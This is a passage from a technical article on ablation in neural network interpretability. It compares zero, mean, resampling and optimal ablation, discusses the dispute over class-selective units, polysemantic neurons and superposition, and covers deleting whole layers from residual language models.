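In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger used such curves to examine Morcos and colleagues' claim, published the same year, that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance. They trained fully connected networks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four, with 250, 500, 250 and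 500 units. The curves are averages over 50 separately trained networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

The scores treat a unit's output T as either on or off. For a ReLU unit, "on" means any value above zero. The first score is entropy, which measures how much the output varies:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A unit that is on for half of the images has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and one that is always on has an entropy of 0. But an output can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the class Y of the image. The second score, mutual information, subtracts the variation that remains when the class is known:

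I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y).

The third is a measure of class selectivity. It compares how often the unit is on for one class with how often it is on overall, and takes the class with the largest difference:

S(T) = max over classes y of Σ p(t|y) log₂ [p(t|y) ÷ p(t)].

Mutual information and selectivity can rank units in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for every image of one class and off for all others has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a selectivity of 3.32 bits. A unit that is on for every image of five classes and off for the rest scores 1 bit on both measures, so it ranks higher than the first unit by mutual information but lower by selectivity.

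Amjad and colleagues first ranked all the units of the MNIST network together. Removing units starting with those that had the lowest mutual information with the class did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights but severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The units with the least information about the class therefore appeared to be the most important to the network.

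When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed. In the first layer, removing units with low mutual information did less damage than random removal, and removing those with high mutual information did more. Ranking by selectivity gave similar results. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked units had almost no effect, though removing units with low selectivity there did more damage than random removal.

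The two results fit together because second-layer units have higher scores than first-layer units but matter less individually. First-layer units detect general features common to many classes, so each one carries little information about the class, but the second layer depends on them. In an invented example, two first-layer units score 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, while two second-layer units score 0.5 and 0.6, and removing them lowers it by 0.5 and 1. Within each layer, the unit with the higher score causes the larger drop, but across all four units, the high scores go with the small drops. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the dropout networks, removing units according to a single ranking across both layers eliminated almost the entire first layer before reaching the second, and accuracy collapsed as the number of removed units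 approached 100, the size of the first layer.

Scores like these are therefore comparable only within a layer. Yvinec and colleagues describe the same limitation for pruning scores. It also affects any experiment that removes the top 1% of units across a whole network, since the selection may mostly reflect which layers have high scores.

The CIFAR-10 curves distinguish idle units from units that can substitute for each other, which a single ratio could not have done. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 units had scores above zero. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect, so the layer had many idle units. In the fourth layer, the network kept its full accuracy with only 100 of the top 250 units, but it did not lose all ability to classify until about 250 were removed, so many of the units in that layer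 could substitute for each other.

In networks with sigmoid activation functions and in networks trained with batch normalisation, the scores had little connection with the damage. Each score also measures only one unit, without accounting for the others. If two units always have the same output, both get a high score, although the network could do without one of them. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two units is on, each unit can have zero mutual information with the class, even though together they determine it completely.

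### Why zero is not neutral

After choosing the units, the researcher has to decide what the rest of the network receives in their place. Replacing a unit's output with zero is harmless only if the output is often near zero anyway. For example, a unit's output might always be between 4.5 and 5.5, with an average of 5. If a unit in the next layer multiplies this output by 2 and adds a bias of −8, its sum lies between 1 and 3 when it has no other input. Only the variation of up to 1 on either side of 2 carries information about the image.

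If the researcher sets the first unit to zero, the sum becomes −8 for every image, and ReLU turns it into 0. This removes the unit's information, but it also shifts the sum by 10, ten times the largest variation the unit ever caused. The second unit would now respond only if its other inputs added up to more than 8, so their information may be lost as well. If the researcher instead sets the first unit to its average of 5, the sum stays at 2, and only the first unit's information is lost. Amjad and colleagues note that this is the same as deleting the unit and adding the weight times the average to the next unit's bias, which here becomes −8 + 2 × 5 = 2.

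Large language models contain an extreme version of this kind of unit. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few values inside LLaMA2-7B that are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly change with the input. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical value is around 0.2. Each occurs at a fixed position in the model's internal state, and only at certain tokens, such as the first one in the text. Setting four of these values to zero in one layer reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing four values of ordinary size had no effect.

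Zero ablation shows that these four values are among the most important in the model, while mean ablation shows that they carry no information about the text. Both results are correct because the model needs only the constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the general point by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation.

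The damage from zeroing varies widely from model to model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that always split its probability equally among seven words, including the correct one, would score 7. Zeroing the massive values raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to about 18,441, but that of Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23. Setting the values to their averages left both models' perplexity unchanged. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models zeroing would damage severely.

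### The alternatives to zero

In the table, a(x) is the output the removed part would normally produce for input x. The first six methods replace that output with another value. The last three change the layer itself.

| Method | What takes the place of the original | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | a(x) → 0 |
| Mean | The average output over many inputs x′ | a(x) → E[a(x′)] |
| Resampling | The output for another input x′, drawn at random | a(x) → a(x′) |
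| Counterfactual | The output for π(x), a version of x with the relevant detail changed | a(x) → a(π(x)) |
| Peak | The most common output: the middle of the fullest bin in a histogram with bins of width ε, starting at y | a(x) → y + ε/2 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | a(x) → a* |
| Re-initialisation | The layer's weights from before training | W → W₀ |
| Re-randomisation | Fresh random weights | W → W_new |
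| Skipping | The layer's input, passed on unchanged | x + f(x) → x |

Skipping a layer that has a residual connection is zero ablation, because it sets everything the layer adds to zero. Re-initialisation returns a layer to its starting weights, and re-randomisation gives it fresh random ones. In both cases the layer still computes something from its input, and even random weights pass on some information about an image. These methods therefore test what training contributed to the layer, rather than the layer's contribution to the network. If a network still works with a layer's starting weights but not with fresh random ones, the starting weights must have suited the rest of the network, which developed around them.

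The mean is a poor replacement when a unit has two typical values. If the unit outputs 0 for half of the inputs and 10 for the rest, its mean is 5, which the next layer has never received. Pochinkov and colleagues found some units with two peaks in their histograms, and proposed the peak method partly for that reason. Resampling always supplies a value that the unit does produce, but that value comes from a different input and may be inconsistent with the activations in the rest of the network.

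Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can worsen a model's predictions. Deletion removes information about the input, and this is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing adds false information. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John". If researchers replace the output of a head that tracks names with its output on a sentence about Anna and Paul, the model loses the head's information about "John" and may also receive false information that points to "Paul".

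Li and Janson's method looks for the constant with the least spoofing. Write N(x) for the intact network's prediction, N(x; v) for its prediction when the removed part outputs v, and L for a measure of the difference between two predictions. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of v that minimises the average of L(N(x; v), N(x)) over the inputs x.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant, a*. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling uses a different constant each time, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best one. Since all these methods remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing. Researchers find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the result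 on separate data no longer improves.

Li and Janson applied the methods to each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median head or block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical head or block was a side effect of using zero as the replacement value.

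That share may be too high. The search for a* adjusts the constant to make the damaged network work as well as possible, and Li and Janson concede that the resulting constant may activate mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task. The optimal method would then understate how much the network relied on the missing part. It also does not remove spoofing completely, since there may be no value that is neutral for the rest of the network.

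### How much the replacement changes the results

Pochinkov and colleagues compared four methods on three language models and an image classifier, ViT. The table shows percentage accuracy after they replaced half of the units in the attention blocks, averaged over three random selections. For the language models, accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
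|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Zero, mean and peak ablation give similar results here because most of these units have outputs centred on zero, which makes the three methods nearly the same. In ViT, the choice of units mattered more than the choice among these three methods. Resampling did much worse, but its replacement outputs came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Outputs from ordinary text or photographs might have done less damage.

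Conclusions about large effects seem to hold whether the removed parts are replaced with zeros or means. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five selected heads lowered the mathematics score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. When Li and Subramani repeated their whole study with means, the drops from the two methods had a correlation across pairs of tasks of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The difference between removing a task's own neurons and those of other tasks grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts with zeros, means or outputs from another input, although the size of the effects depended on the method.

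The full ranking of parts is less stable. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual replacement, which changes only the names in the sentence and so creates few contradictions. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. They removed one head or block at a time, so most of the effects were probably small enough for a disturbance of similar size to reorder them easily. Li and Subramani removed whole sets of parts and measured accuracy, which smaller disturbances often leave unchanged. Zeros or means are probably good enough for testing whether a selected group matters, but a researcher ranking individual heads should check the ranking with a second method.

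All these replacements create combinations of values that did not occur in training, which researchers call the off-distribution problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of altering a network's internal values and found that each produced values further from natural ones than two sets of natural values were from each other. Li and Janson argue that this is almost unavoidable, because any one unit's output can be predicted almost exactly from the outputs of the other units in its layer. But an unusual combination does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to a normal one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore tries to detect which interventions are harmful, using cases where the correct answer is known.

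Training with dropout can make zero a safe replacement, because the network loses random units throughout training and learns to treat a zero as missing information. Amjad and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their dropout networks for digits and clothing, replacing units with zero did less damage than replacing them with their mean, especially in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, neither method was consistently better. But dropout also changes the network being studied. Li and Janson point out that it encourages a network to spread each computation over many units, so removing any one of them does little harm.

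## Deciding which features a unit or layer carries

A feature is anything about the input that a network can use, such as a vertical stroke or the presence of a bed. With good controls, a researcher can show that removing part X lowers performance on task T more than removing a comparable part does. This result alone doesn't show that X represents the feature needed for T.

### From a drop to a feature

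This inference can fail because X may only pass on a signal computed earlier in the network. Suppose unit A detects beds and unit B, one layer later, copies A's output to the rest of the network. Both units respond to pictures of beds, and removing either one lowers accuracy on bedrooms by the same amount, even though B only carries information about beds and doesn't help detect them.

X may also set a scale that later layers rely on. Many language models rescale a layer's inputs to a standard length. If three inputs are 3, 4 and 12, their length is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and dividing by it gives 0.23, 0.31 and 0.92. If a researcher removes the 12, the length falls to 5 and the other two inputs become 0.6 and 0.8, 2.6 times their previous values. Even if the third input were almost constant, like the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, removing it would disturb everything that depends on the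 other two.

Alternatively, X may serve every task. Removing an edge detector from the first layer of an image classifier lowers accuracy on bedrooms, but also on dogs and lorries, so the drop on bedrooms doesn't mean the detector is specific to bedrooms.

A drop in performance also doesn't prove that the network has lost the information. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports a first-layer ablation that lowered performance on one class of Japanese characters by 30.9 points. It also mapped each layer's responses in two dimensions and counted how many of each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. The share of same-class neighbours hardly changed in the hidden layers and fell only in the output layer. Much of the information that separates the characters therefore seems to have survived in a form that the output layer could no longer use. But the share is an average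 over all ten classes, so the worst-hit class could still have lost information.

### Double dissociation

Testing a second task shows whether X is specific to the first, but one comparison is not enough. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Part removed | Task 1, % | Task 2, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| X | 60 | 88 |
| Z | 75 | 89 |
| Y | 87 | 55 |

Removing X lowers the score on task 1 by 30 points and on task 2 by 2. This is a single dissociation, and task 1 may just be more fragile than task 2. Removing Z produces the same pattern, so it doesn't rule out that explanation. Removing Y does rule it out, because the score drops by 35 points on task 2 and only 3 on task 1, whereas a more fragile task 1 should have dropped more. Together, the results for X and Y form a double dissociation, which also rules out the possibility that either part serves both tasks equally.

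With this design, X could still be a relay on a path that only task 1 uses. The design also shows only that the two tasks depend on different parts, not what those parts contain. If task 1 is addition and task 2 is spelling, X might encode the sizes of the numbers, the rule for carrying a digit, or just the fact that the text contains digits. To find out which, the researcher needs tasks that differ in only one of these respects, such as adding numbers and copying them.

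### The dispute over class-selective units

Researchers have argued longest about class-selective units, such as a unit that is active almost only for pictures of dogs. The network seems to need such a unit to recognise dogs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest).

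Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average output for all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

They used a fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network with residual connections for ImageNet. They held one unit's output at zero at a time and recorded the change in test loss, an error measure that also accounts for the network's confidence. They chose zero because replacing filter outputs in the CIFAR-10 network with their averages did more damage, the opposite of what the usual argument for mean ablation would suggest.

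In the digit network, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Amjad and colleagues' curves showed that combining data from different layers can create such a correlation by itself, but Morcos and colleagues also calculated it for each layer separately. The negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and warned that explaining networks through such units could be misleading.

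Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over classes had hidden the damage. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One filter in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

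Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class. The test set has 200 images of each place, or 73,000 in all, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points is about 146 images. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, so about half the loss comes from two of the 365 classes. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

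For more than half of the filters in that layer, removing the filter lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes could be large by chance, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues mixed the filters' outputs with a random rotation, zeroed one of the resulting combinations and rotated back. Without the zeroing, the two rotations cancel and the network is unchanged. Removing random combinations did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing actual filters, so chance alone does not explain the large drops.

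Removing the more selective filters caused larger drops in accuracy on the worst-hit class but smaller drops in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore reproduced the earlier measurement but rejected the conclusion that selective units are unimportant. Selectivity was still an imperfect guide to which class a filter's removal would hurt most. The team trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the filter's selectivity for each class. On filters from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, far more often than the one in 365 expected by chance.

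Both studies damaged networks that had already learned to use their selective units. Neither could show whether networks have to learn such units. For that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity.

They averaged the index over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective to name a class. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

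| Network | Images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No clear change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

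Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength they tried, from about 52% down to about 25% at the strongest.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving the class signal from single filters to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combinations of outputs with the highest selectivity. The penalty had lowered that maximum too in most layers, but it stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers. The networks may have kept their class signals there and spread them across filters.

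This is good evidence that image classifiers do not need strongly class-selective units. It does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' result, because a network trained without the penalty can still depend on its bed filter. The same distinction applies to DETR, where training without an encoder differs from damaging the encoder after training.

The index also measures selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A wheel detector responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so its class selectivity may be low even though it detects a specific feature. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units tuned to edges of a particular orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less tuned ones. Penalising class selectivity gives little evidence about whether networks need units tuned to features like wheels or edges.

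### Grouping units by what they do

Another way to look for features is to group units first and name the groups afterwards. The experimenters in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* placed every unit of their clothing classifier on a map, with units that responded similarly to the test images close together. They then coloured the map in different ways: by response to one example image, by class selectivity, and by a matching index for ablation,

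ablation selectivity = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) ÷ (Δ_max + Δ_rest),

where Δ_max is the change in accuracy for the most affected class and Δ_rest is the average change for the others.

Each colouring showed groups, but the groups differed between colourings. The units most selective for trousers were not necessarily the most active on images of trousers, and the units whose removal most impaired recognition of trousers formed a third pattern.

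Part of the disagreement may come from the ablation index. Ordinary selectivity stays between 0 and 1 because outputs after ReLU are never negative, but the ablation index can exceed 1 because removing a unit can raise accuracy on some classes. If removal lowers accuracy on one class by 5 points and raises it on the others by 4 on average, the index is (5 + 4) ÷ (5 − 4) = 9. If the other classes don't change, the index is only 1. The experimenters rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, which makes the map readable, but units with a denominator close to zero can still dominate it. The size of the accuracy drop for each class is safer evidence.

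### Features spread over many units

All of these experiments remove one unit at a time or treat each unit's effect separately. This works badly when a network spreads a feature over many units, just as removing one of ten similar filters shows little.

Zhou and colleagues also removed filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters made a negligible difference. Because they chose the filters by the damage caused, chance probably inflates these figures somewhat, but hardly by 40 points. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an image-generating network in which switching off twenty units together removed more than half of the tree pixels it drew.

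A model can sometimes do without a well-known unit that tracks a feature. An earlier language model had a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a later test in which removing this neuron had little effect on the model's ability to detect sentiment. To test whether a feature depends more on a single unit or a combination of units, they propose removing the best single unit for the feature, then the best combination, and comparing how much each removal harms the model's performance on inputs that contain the feature.

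To remove a combination, unlike zeroing a unit, the researcher must first calculate how much of it is present. Suppose the combination for "curve" is 0.6 of unit 1 plus 0.8 of unit 2, and the units output 5 and 10. The amount of "curve" is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The researcher subtracts 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 from the first output and 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 from the second, leaving −1.6 and 1.2. The amount of "curve" is now 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0, and whatever else the two units carry remains. If accuracy on round objects falls further than after zeroing either unit, the network relies more on the combination than on either unit alone.

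A single unit can also serve several features, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. If a unit helps to recognise both cats and cars, removing it impairs recognition of both, so it can look like a general-purpose unit when it has two specific functions. Polysemantic units also obscure double dissociations, because two unrelated tasks may share a few of them by accident.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran into both problems when they tried to cut a network down to one skill. They trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. Some bits at the start of each string specify which of the other bits to check, and the network has to report whether the number of ones among those is odd or even. Two of the hardest tasks used entirely separate sets of nine bits, so there was no obvious reason for them to share neurons.

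The researchers scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on the first task, then removed neurons starting with the lowest scores. Performance on the first task fell quickly. It often recovered after 1,000 more training steps, which are too few to learn the task from scratch, so part of what the network had learned must have survived. When they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first task, they could often restore some performance on the second task as well, so the neurons needed for the first task also carried part of the second. How entangled the two tasks were depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly.

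Michaud and colleagues then continued training on the first task with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then remove more neurons without hurting the first task, and could not recover the second task at any level of pruning. How well a feature is confined to a few units therefore depends on training as well as on the task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues held most of a language model's weights at zero during training. Many of the neurons necessary for a task then matched recognisable concepts.

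The result was less clear-cut in Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary language model. Michaud and colleagues removed either random parts of the model or the parts with the lowest scores for Python code. After moderate retraining, both versions predicted Python about equally well. The researchers found no separate set of Python neurons, though they concede that a better selection method might find one.

Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than removing other tasks' neurons did. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because they did not retrain the network. A neuron can matter a great deal to one task before retraining, even if other neurons could learn to perform the same function.

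### The case for one job per neuron

For several years most researchers explained polysemantic neurons by superposition. On this account, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated features. If that is right, ablating single neurons in a language model is a nearly hopeless way to find features. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to disentangle the features.

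In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main examples. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

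Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can output negative as well as positive values, and each of these two directions is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many poles that seem to mix unrelated features turn out to detect extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

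The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job. Counting by poles also matters for ablation, because setting a neuron to zero removes both poles. Removing a neuron with one clean job in each direction can therefore damage two unrelated abilities.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of this with experiments that switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's answer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a mixture if judged by its inputs alone, but its output has a single effect in both cases, making the word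 "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

An ablation study of this neuron could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. If removing it made the model worse at answering questions about software and questions about the Bible, a researcher with only those two test sets would conclude that the neuron is used for both subjects.

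Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So even if Cammarata is right that each neuron represents only one feature, dozens of neurons can represent the same feature, and removing one of them will still show little.

Other recent work also suggests that few neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's computation needs no more units when it uses neurons than when it uses sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons for each token and zeroed the rest. In one model with 4,096 neurons per layer in its active blocks,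 keeping 320 of them raised the loss by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A larger model may have tidier neurons and still be harder to explain, because there are more of them to account for in every prediction. Since the neurons kept in this test change from token to token, it also does not show that anyone could remove the other 78% or so for good.

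Some researchers reject the larger claim. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the evidence but questions the choice of prompts. People study models partly to foresee behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which an ordinary sample of text may not contain. The objection also applies to ablation, since a neuron that has one function on web text may have another that the text never triggers.

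### When removing something helps

Removing some units improves performance, which suggests that not every unit carries a useful feature. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Kanda and colleagues (2020) in which deleting object-selective units from a fully connected layer improved classification. Zhou and colleagues found that whenever they removed a filter, performance on a few classes improved slightly.

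Competition between the outputs can explain such gains, and may do so for unit 3 of the digit classifier. A filter that correctly detects beds also raises the score for "bedroom" when the picture shows a hospital ward. Removing the filter can correct that answer, but can also make the network miss some real bedrooms. The classes that gained in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had no evident connection with what the filter detected, so small chance shifts in the scores may account for those gains.

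A different kind of gain comes from connections that never help, which arise when a network sends many signals through a channel too narrow to keep them apart. The simplest case is three signals in a channel of two numbers, where the best arrangement gives them directions 120 degrees apart. Each signal reaches its own destination with strength 1, but also reaches the other two with strength −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These extra connections are useless, but training cannot delete them without harming the useful ones, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

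*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, documents such connections in a one-layer transformer. The model's channel is 256 numbers wide and has to serve 4,096 tokens. The researchers multiplied out the paths through the model to get the effective strength of every connection, such as the one from each token to the score of each possible next token. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. A researcher can remove these connections separately, even though the model itself cannot.

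The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", as though the two formed a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only ever makes predictions worse, so removing it lowers the loss. Throughout the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so a connection's strength was a poor sign of its value.

The harm is usually small, because other paths outweigh the wrong contribution. The "utions" connection had about a thousand times less effect on the model's output than the most influential connections from "IN". Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, so the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowered that probability by about 10%. The vast majority of the connections with the largest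 effects were helpful.

Ablating one path at a time can be misleading in the same model. One of its features is active at line breaks and receives strong signals about a token's position in the text along two paths, one direct and one through attention. In the intact model, the two signals nearly cancel, so together they add only a fixed offset. If a researcher removed only the direct path, nothing would cancel the signal through attention, and the feature would start to vary with position. It would then look as though the direct path had supplied information about position that the feature needs.

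Deciding whether a removal helps also takes a lot of data, since a single connection typically improves some predictions and worsens others. Transformer Circuits Thread reports using a billion tokens to estimate the net effect of each connection in a random sample. On a test set of 10,000 images, a gain of 0.1 percentage points is only 10 images, and a researcher who tests hundreds of units will find a few gains of that size by luck. Checking them on a second set of images can help show which are real, as in Huang's test of attention heads.

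## Removing whole layers from residual networks and language models

Removing just five attention heads made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at mathematics. Yet researchers have deleted dozens of whole layers from a language model, with all their heads and neurons, and seen little change on some common tests. The network still runs because of its residual connections. It is harder to tell whether the deleted layers did anything useful, because the answer depends on the test.

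### Why a network can survive the loss of a layer

In a network with residual connections, layer k receives x_k and passes on

x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k).

Applying this rule to all L layers in turn gives

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

In a residual network, the final output is the original input plus one contribution from each layer. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Deleting layer k removes its contribution, f_k(x_k), from the sum. It also changes the input to every later layer, starting with the next one, which now computes f_{k+1}(x_k) instead of f_{k+1}(x_{k+1}).

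In an invented example, three layers each add 10% of whatever they receive. Starting from 10, they add 1, 1.1 and 1.21, for a total of 13.31. Without the second layer, the third receives 11 instead of 12.1 and adds only 1.1, so the total is 12.1, about 9% lower. Of the missing 1.21, 1.1 is what the deleted layer would have added, and 0.11 is the drop in what the third layer adds.

A plain network has no such sum, because each layer replaces its input: x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k). Suppose three plain layers multiply by 3, subtract 25 and multiply by 4. An input of 10 becomes 30, then 5, then 20. Without the middle layer, the last layer receives 30 and returns 120, six times the original output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie first demonstrated the contrast in 2016 with image classifiers. They removed single layers from trained networks and found that residual networks mostly kept working, while a plain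 VGG network did not.

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum and also alters later terms, because each layer works on what the earlier ones produced. Losing one term would hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent. Deletion should be fairly safe where the residual stream changes slowly, because the input to a block of layers is then already close to its output. It should also do less harm late in the network, where fewer layers remain to receive the altered input.

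### Choosing a block to delete

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turned this reasoning into a procedure and applied it to seven language models with 32 to 80 layers:

1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. Run the intact model on sample texts. For every possible starting layer ℓ, measure the distance between the stream entering layer ℓ and the stream entering layer ℓ + n.
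3. Find the starting layer with the smallest average distance.
4. Delete the n layers from there on, and pass the input of the first deleted layer straight to the first layer after the gap.
5. Optionally, give the model some recovery training, or healing. Gromov and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

The distance is the angle between the two streams, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

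d(x_ℓ, x_{ℓ+n}) = (1/π) arccos[(x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n}) ÷ (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖)].

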